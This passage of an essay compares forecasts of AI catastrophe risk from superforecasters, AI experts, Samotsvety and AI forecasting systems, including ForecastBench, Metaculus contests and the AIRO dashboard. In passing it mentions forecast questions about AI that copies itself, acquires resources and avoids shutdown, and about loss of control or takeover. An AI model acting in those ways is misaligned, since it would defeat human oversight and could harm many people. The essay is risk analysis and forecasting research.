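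The XPT figures also show disagreement about both when AI would become dangerous and how dangerous it would be. If experts and superforecasters had disagreed only about how dangerous AI would be, the ratio of the experts' estimates to the superforecasters' should have been similar at every date. It was 35 for 2030, about 7 for 2050 and about 6 for 2100. Experts thus expected the danger earlier, but a gap remained even for the period to 2100.

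LEAP's experts had seen nearly four more years of fast AI progress than the XPT's experts, yet their estimate for 2100 was less than half as high. The most likely reason is that the two groups are made up of different people. LEAP includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, while many of the XPT's experts had links to effective altruism. The choice of experts seems to affect the estimate at least as much as recent AI progress does.

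The institute's summary of the survey doesn't include superforecasters' median estimates for catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether they have moved towards the experts since 2022. But superforecasters gave a higher chance than experts did of a smaller event, at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, so they don't doubt that AI will do serious harm. If they still give catastrophe a low probability, they must think such harm will rarely become thousands or millions of times worse.

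Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster AI progress is more dangerous because governments and society have less time to adapt. But some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity.

A reader who trusts the fast side's record on AI progress can combine that side's progress forecasts with the experts' estimates of danger, which are 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. If those were the only possibilities, the experts' overall estimate of 5% would imply a 38% chance of rapid progress, since 0.38 × 10% + 0.62 × 2% is about 5%. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 80% would raise the overall estimate to 8.4%. This changes the timeline without assuming that people who forecast timelines well also judge danger well.

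The difference between 2% and 10% may come from something other than speed, though. In Alexander's example, a bad economy in 2027 may be more likely if the Democrats win in 2026, but perhaps only because the economy was already bad and helped them win. Similarly, governments' decision not to regulate AI might both speed up its progress and make it dangerous. The estimates are still good for deciding what to believe after seeing rapid progress, but they are less useful for deciding whether to slow it down.

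### What people need to know to judge the danger

There is some reason to expect skill at forecasting AI progress to carry over to forecasting catastrophe. Someone who predicts AI's abilities well probably knows how companies train AI systems and where those systems fail, and this knowledge is also relevant to whether people can control them. The danger also depends partly on how fast AI progresses.

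Expertise may also matter more for AI than for geopolitics. A commenter on the XPT results pointed out that geopolitical forecasters can usually look at similar past events, which is much harder with AI. Another replied that extinction by rogue AI would involve some kind of war or struggle, so estimating the risk is partly a geopolitical forecast. Someone who builds language models has no special knowledge of how such a struggle would go, and superforecasters may know more. Both points seem right. Geopolitical skill helps with forecasting how governments would respond, but much less with forecasting what a superintelligent opponent could do.

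*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) retells scenario planner Kees van der Heijden's story about a large maker of mainframe computers. Its planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, measured in millions of instructions per second, but didn't think seriously about whether people would use that power on mainframes, laptops or game consoles. Even if their total was exactly right, they couldn't have worked out from it what to build. Someone could predict AI's score on every test and make a similar mistake about its effects. Kokotajlo, who forecast AI's abilities well but its political effects badly, is a small example.

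The example below calculates how much carry-over matters. It uses 13% and 50% for the chance of AGI by 2070, and 6% and 38% for the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives. The 13% and the 6% come from different groups of superforecasters, so the results are only illustrative. In the previous section's example, a good record on AI progress gave the fast side 71% of the weight.

| Weight on Samotsvety's estimates | Chance of AGI by 2070 | Danger if it arrives | Product |
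|---|---|---|---|
| Half for both | 31.5% | 22% | 6.9% |
| 71% for AGI, half for danger | 39% | 22% | 8.6% |
| 71% for both | 39% | 29% | 11.3% |

The estimate rises by about a quarter if we trust the fast side more about AGI alone, and by almost two-thirds if we trust it that much more about danger too. All three results would be higher if we multiplied each group's numbers before averaging across groups, because the group that thinks AGI is more likely also thinks it is more dangerous. With half the weight on each group, that method gives 9.9%.

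The XPT gives little support for using the last row, because people who scored better on its short-run questions had much the same views about long-run risk as people who scored worse. A reader could reasonably put somewhat more than half the weight on the fast side's estimate of danger, since knowledge of AI must help somewhat in judging that danger, but nobody has measured how much extra weight it justifies.

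### Accuracy over longer horizons

Skill may also fade as forecasts look further ahead. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) reviews the few studies that have scored old predictions about technology, most of which look only three to five years ahead. In one study it cites, Fye and coworkers found that 38% to 39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those looking further.

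A forecast counted as a success if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. A five-year forecast could therefore be off by 18 months and a 20-year forecast by six years. The long-range forecasts did much worse despite their much wider margin.

Computing may be easier to predict than most subjects. Albright (2002) reviewed forecasts made in 1967 about technology in 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in all other fields. This is mildly encouraging for long-range forecasts of AI's abilities, but it is no reason to expect similar success in forecasting wars, laws or the behaviour of whole societies, on which the risk of AI catastrophe largely depends.

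Neither study shows whether the best short-range forecasters also do better than others over longer periods. When the XPT ended, nobody had tested superforecasters on forecasts for 2050 or 2100. The tournament's remaining questions will help a little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a plan to use those that resolve by 2030 to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead also did well over shorter periods, and whether they hold different views about long-run risk.

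Being humble about long-range forecasts doesn't favour either side. Because skill fades further into the future, good forecasters should give less weight to their own theories and more to how often similar things have happened, which ought to bring their forecasts closer together. But the two sides disagree about whether to compare AI with earlier technologies or with the arrival of a smarter species.

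### The case against deferring to anyone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think no group's estimate deserves this kind of trust. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. People have suggested comparing extinction by AI with the extinction of animals and with the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor think neither comparison is evidence about whether we will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

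Forecasters can also calculate a risk from a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand how an impact's size relates to its frequency and effects, so they can estimate the risk from impacts far larger than any they have observed. There is no such theory of AI. Some researchers estimate when AGI will arrive by comparing computers with the human brain, but even if they are right, we still wouldn't know whether people would lose control of it.

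That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster could defend by pointing to a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we wouldn't believe an excellent election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year, because elections are too different from alien landings. They also note that the XPT's forecasts varied widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

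They add a mathematical argument about rare events. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%. The first is better, but to have a 95% chance of seeing this in their scores, someone would need about a hundred million forecasts from each using the log score, or about a trillion using the Brier score. A group could therefore exaggerate small risks enormously and still have an excellent record.

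This result depends on the two people forecasting different events, so that most of the difference between their scores is due to luck in which events happen. If they forecast the same events, their scores are identical on the 99% of questions where the true probability is at least 1%, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough to tell them apart with the log score. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. Even larger disagreements would take fewer questions. If one person gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, another gives one in a million, and none of them happens, the results favour the second person by 20 to 1. So we could measure skill with small probabilities, but it is hard to find hundreds of independent rare events that have much in common with an AI catastrophe.

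Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high, because worry about AI draws people into AI safety and forecasting, and because the log score's penalty is unlimited when a forecaster gives zero probability to an event that happens. If they had to trust someone, they would choose superforecasters over AI experts, since research has found that trained forecasters outperform specialists. This preference fits poorly with their aliens example. If success at forecasting geopolitics is no evidence of skill at judging AI extinction risk, it can't be a reason to favour superforecasters.

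Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people who have forecast AI milestones well will probably do so again. They would allow deference to these forecasters about AI's abilities but not about its danger. Even on abilities, they want better questions. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this as success in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% estimate but thought policymakers could learn very little from it.

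People have to decide what to do even if nobody can estimate the risk. One reader pointed out that someone who thinks such estimates are impossible can't also be confident, as Narayanan and Kapoor are, that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with people who want to limit others' freedom. That principle is reasonable for governments, but it doesn't reduce the risk of doing nothing.

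People who decline to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe often still make decisions that imply an estimate. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 trillion and would cut the risk by a tenth. If we value each life at $2.2 million, a catastrophe that kills 800 million people is a loss of $1,760 trillion, and the measure is worth its cost if the risk is above about 0.6%. Someone who accepts these assumptions and rejects the measure is acting as if the risk were lower than that. The measure is worth its cost at both the superforecasters' estimate of 2.13% and Samotsvety's of 25%. If it cost $10 trillion, the threshold would be about 6%, and the decision would depend on which group we defer to.

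Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations because the stakes are so high that even a 1% risk seems to justify drastic policies. They would rather governments choose policies that help across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Their objection is about public policy, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. Someone choosing a career or a charity could therefore agree with much of their argument and still want a probability estimate.

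### Questions that could test views of the danger

If good evidence about the danger is lacking, forecasters could produce some by answering questions about the steps that might lead to a catastrophe or prevent one. Several groups have begun to do this.

| Question | Who has forecast it | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | LEAP experts, superforecasters and public | 62%, 70% and 35% |
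| The US, UK or EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030 | LEAP experts and superforecasters | 50% from both |
| Cybercrime losses that people report to the FBI for 2031 | LEAP experts | $46 billion if progress is slow, $70 billion if it is rapid |
| Testers find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | Blake and Yael, the sceptic and the concerned expert from the adversarial collaboration | 15% and 31.5% |
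| Misalignment incidents cause harm at various levels of severity | AI models, for the institute's AIRO dashboard | Updated weekly |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes the project in the last row. The project's questions also cover epidemics and cyber incidents. Harford sees an advantage in this approach, because we can observe smaller losses of money and life and may learn something from them about larger ones.

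We may not learn much about the chance of an AI catastrophe from smaller AI accidents. The experts' 62% is equivalent to expecting an average of about one event with 50 or more deaths by 2050, if we ignore the part of the question about financial damage. A catastrophe that killed 800 million people would be 16 million times as large, or about seven tenfold increases in deaths. If events become half as common with each tenfold increase, the chance of such a catastrophe is about 0.7%. If they become a quarter as common, it is about 0.005%. Astronomers can make this kind of calculation for asteroids because they have thousands of observations. A handful of AI accidents wouldn't be enough to determine which rate is right, and a deliberate takeover might not follow the pattern of accidents at all.

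The harm question also does little to separate the groups. Both experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened by 2050, would happen by 2031. That puts the overall chance of one by 2031 at about 16% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. If one does happen by then, the result will favour the superforecasters by only 1.1 to 1.

The same is true of the questions asked so far about safety measures. The institute has studied how far safeguards would reduce the risk of AI-assisted biological attacks, and its chief executive says that superforecasters and specialists tend to agree fairly closely on this. Both LEAP groups also put the chance of a government restricting an AI release at 50%. On June 12, 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't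 count for the forecasting question because Anthropic had already released the models, but it shows that governments' reactions can produce evidence quickly.

The best questions would be about what follows a smaller AI disaster, since forecasters disagree about whether one would lead to effective protection. Suppose sceptics give an 80% chance that a major government would impose binding limits within a year of an AI accident that kills 1,000 people, and worried forecasters give 40%. If such an accident happened, limits within the year would favour the sceptics' view by 2 to 1, and no limits would favour the worried forecasters' view by 3 to 1. Forecasters would still need to check whether the limits worked, because a law that companies ignored would offer little protection.

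## AI models as a third group of skilled forecasters

By mid-2026, the best AI models were about as accurate as skilled human forecasters on the kinds of questions that made superforecasters and Samotsvety famous, so a reader could treat these models as a third group to defer to. AI models' estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe falls between the superforecasters' and Samotsvety's.

An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through a long research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) tried one made by the company FutureSearch. He asked for the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8. It cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement suggests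 that AI and human forecasters approach such questions in similar ways, but nobody will know for years whether they are right.

### How ForecastBench scores forecasts

The main evidence of AI systems' skill comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's running comparison of AI systems with people. Epoch AI points out that it uses only questions about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. Each round has 500 questions. The institute generates half of them automatically from sources such as share prices and economic statistics ("dataset questions") and takes the other half from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket ("market questions").

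The institute calculates a forecaster's score by adjusting their average Brier score for the difficulty of the questions, taking the square root, subtracting it from 1 and multiplying by 100. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and someone who always answers 50% scores 50. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI system, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for AI models with no special tuning. The equivalent adjusted Brier scores are about 0.097 for both superforecasters and the best AI system, and 0.138 for ordinary people.

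AI systems quickly caught up with superforecasters. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model they tested. They mentioned a podcast on which the election forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Nine months after their paper, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to produce the final answer.

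### What parity means

"Parity" means that the gap between the AI systems and the superforecasters was small enough that it could be luck. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the superforecasters would lead by at least the observed gap about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. These results don't prove that the systems are equally good, because a small test can miss a real difference.

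On market questions alone, Cassi's system led the superforecasters by 0.0047 on the difficulty-adjusted Brier score, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026). The published margins of error imply a standard error of about 0.012 for that lead, so it would have had to be about 0.024 to be statistically significant. That threshold is larger than the advantage either the system or the superforecasters had over the market price.

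The human forecasts in the comparison are also out of date. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made them in July 2024, working largely alone, although they normally discuss questions and update their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to defend them, but the objection is fair. Today's AI systems are answering different questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

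Market questions add another complication because forecasters can see a recent market price before they answer. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they were given. After allowing for the number of entries tested, none clearly beat it, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than always answering 50%. They would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price.

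### Contests on the same questions

Metaculus runs contests that avoid most of these problems. A team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answers the same questions as the bots over the same months, and Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. The table uses results from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

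| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The gap had almost disappeared by summer 2026. If the teams were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur about 94% of the time. The best individual Pros still beat every individual bot, but the number who did fell from nine of the ten in spring to four in summer.

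Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cups, where they compete against human users of the site. Preseen's system came third in the spring 2026 cup. On August 20, with the summer cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports both results but compares them to exhibition matches rather than strict tests. De Neufville works with Preseen, so this caution goes against his interest.

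AI systems qualify as skilled forecasters by the standards we applied to Samotsvety. Samotsvety's only direct comparison with superforecasters and Metaculus was a 50-question contest. AI systems have faced top human forecasters over several seasons, with 99 shared questions in spring 2026 alone.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of AI models' forecasts of catastrophes. It uses the four eligible models that score highest on Epoch AI's index of general capability, with at most one from each model family. At launch, these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

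The models work separately. The Forecasting Research Institute lets each one choose its own web searches and read the results. Each model then submits its probabilities with a short explanation and a list of its main sources. The dashboard shows the unweighted median of the four answers. The table compares the dashboard's figures from September 10 with earlier estimates for the same kind of AI catastrophe.

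| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO's four models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The models' estimate for 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters' and about two and a half times that of LEAP's experts. The models' estimates for 2030, 2050 and 2100 are all very close to those of the XPT's AI experts. The superforecasters' estimates are four years old, so events since then may explain part of their gap with the models. But the LEAP experts' estimate is only about three months older than the models', and it is also much lower.

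The models' forecasts differ from human forecasts mainly on AI, and are roughly the same for nuclear war, pandemics and other causes of catastrophe combined. The models' probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 is 19%, and subtracting their figure for AI leaves about 7%. The same subtraction gives about 7% for the XPT superforecasters and 5% for LEAP's experts.

The median hides some disagreement among the four models. For 2050, Opus 5 gave the lowest forecast, 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra gave the highest, 7.5%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two forecasts averaged 6% and were both between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the models were therefore fairly close together, and Opus 5 was well below them.

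In a column published on October 22, Harford reports that the figure for 2050 had already fallen to less than 5%, while the figure for 2030 was still just under 0.5% and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 was still 8.5%. With only four models, different answers from one or two of them could have caused the drop, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the outlook had improved.

### Whether the models break the tie

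If a reader gives the superforecasters, Samotsvety and the AI models equal weight, the linear pool falls from 13.6% to 13.1% and the log-odds pool rises from 7.8% to 9.1%. Adding the models makes little difference to someone who was already averaging the two human groups, because the models' estimate is close to that average.

The models' estimate matters much more to a reader who had trusted only one group of forecasters. A reader who had trusted only the superforecasters, and now gives the models half the weight, would go from 2.13% to 7.2% with the linear pool or 5.2% with the log-odds pool. A reader who had trusted only Samotsvety would go from 25% to about 19% or 18%, respectively. The models' estimate is therefore evidence against both extremes, if it deserves this much weight.

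AIRO's models may not forecast well enough to justify deferring to them. Most of the systems that matched superforecasters were specialised, such as Cassi's, while AIRO gives general-purpose models a simpler set of research tools. But in November 2026, Alexander estimated that general-purpose models were only about six months behind the specialised systems and would match top human forecasters by the end of the year. The doubt is therefore a reason to discount AIRO's figures a little, but not to ignore them.

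A more serious doubt is that the models may not be independent of the two camps. They learned from text that includes both camps' arguments and estimates, and they can find more of both on the web. Simply averaging 2.13% and 25% would give 7.8% or 13.6%, depending on the formula, and the models' 12.3% lies between those results. We can't tell from that number alone whether the models weighed the arguments or combined other people's conclusions. If they combined conclusions, a reader who adds the models' forecast to the other two counts the same opinions twice.

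ForecastBench's baseline models had almost no skill on market questions until they were given a market price, and models could depend on published estimates in the same way when they forecast AI risk. However, those baseline models had no research tools, and the bots in Metaculus' contests nearly matched the Pros without access to their forecasts, so the better systems can do much of the forecasting themselves. Researchers could test whether AIRO's models depend on published estimates of AI risk by blocking web pages that contain them, though the models' training data would still include many.

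Even if the models have no new information, their judgement could be useful. Someone who can't assess the arguments would benefit from a well-read judge with a good record who has studied both sides. The models' estimate should then count as one reader's opinion of the debate, not as separate evidence about AI.

We also shouldn't count the four models as four independent judges, because they come from two companies and learned from much of the same text, so they probably share many errors. At an illustrative correlation of 0.6, four models provide only as much information as 1.4 independent ones. In the spring contest, Metaculus found that the best bot scored −4.51 on its own, while teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2. A second bot seems to have helped a little, and an eighth or ninth hardly at all. The companies' training may also push their models' estimates of the danger from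 AI up or down.

The instructions a model receives could also affect its forecasts. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for forecasting how many cars Tesla will deliver this quarter, but applying it to the risk of AI catastrophe means accepting the sceptics' side of the argument.

Alexander notes that AI forecasters, like people, also tend to underestimate AI progress. If faster progress makes AI more dangerous, this suggests that the models' estimates of the risk are too low. AIRO gives a rough idea of how large the effect is over the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute asked each model to assume that AI's capabilities in March 2027 will be at the 75th percentile of that model's own forecast. The estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42,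 from 0.47% to about 0.67%. The effect on estimates for 2100 could be larger or smaller.

Finally, AI systems' track records, like those of other forecasters, come from short-term questions. All the questions in Metaculus' spring contest resolved by May 2026, within about five months of its start. A typical question was whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Success on such questions is no better evidence of good judgement about 2100 for an AI system than for a superforecaster.

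### Experiments that people can't do

AI forecasters are easier to study than people because a model can answer the same question thousands of times, for different dates and levels of harm, without getting tired or remembering its earlier answers. Researchers could therefore measure how much an estimate changes with the wording, which would be useful for AI risk because the public's answers depended heavily on how researchers asked the question.

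Models can also answer large numbers of conditional questions, about how likely one event is if another happens, but so far they are worse at these than at ordinary questions. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier, the models did significantly worse on conditional questions and seemed partly to misunderstand the task. Experts he spoke to thought models were improving but still behind top superforecasters. AIRO's conditional forecasts therefore deserve less trust than its main ones.

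If models become good at conditional questions, they could help distinguish causes from correlations. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% without strict regulation and 2% with it, and the speed of AI progress makes no difference. Suppose also that 80% of futures with rapid progress lack strict regulation, compared with 20% of those with slow progress. A forecaster asked only about speed should answer 8.4% for rapid progress and 3.6% for slow, which makes speed look dangerous. Asking about all four combinations of speed and regulation would show that speed makes no difference once regulation is held fixed. Ten such factors would have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a panel of people but manageable for AI models.

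Researchers can test a model's long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcomes. They could take a model trained only on text from before 2023, ask it how AI would progress up to 2026, and score its forecasts immediately. People can't take this test because they can't forget the past three years. But the model might find the answer, for example through a search that returns an article written after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of research on AI forecasters, casts doubt on several claims that AI had beaten superforecasters because they relied on tests of this kind, and many of the researchers behind those claims admitted that information had leaked.

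Careful controls can reduce the problem. Good Judgment describes a test in which the Financial Times had an AI system forecast US interest rate decisions going back to November 2024, with checks on what information the model could already have. The system only matched the market, and it relied heavily on market prices. Even a perfect test of this kind would measure an old model's skill, and today's models might have different strengths.

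The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization in which players build societies over thousands of years, to compare how well AI systems handle ordinary, conditional and causal questions. Each real-life situation has only one outcome, but the institute can restart a saved game many times and see how often each outcome occurs. It can also change one thing in the saved game, such as whether two countries are at war, and measure the effect directly.

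Replaying a game would also make it much easier to test forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a society a 2% chance of collapse and another gives it 25%. A single game without a collapse favours the lower forecast by only 1.3 to 1, just as a century without an AI catastrophe would. But if the true chance is 2%, 20 replays would typically favour the lower forecast by about 70 to 1. A thousand replays would give an estimate of the true chance with a standard error of less than half a percentage point.

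Freeciv has fixed rules, unlike real AI development. Alexander expects the game to provide only preliminary evidence, assuming that moving from ordinary to causal questions is about as hard there as in the real world. The results could show that a forecaster handles small probabilities well or can tell what causes a disaster, but not whether that forecaster is right about how a superintelligent AI would behave.
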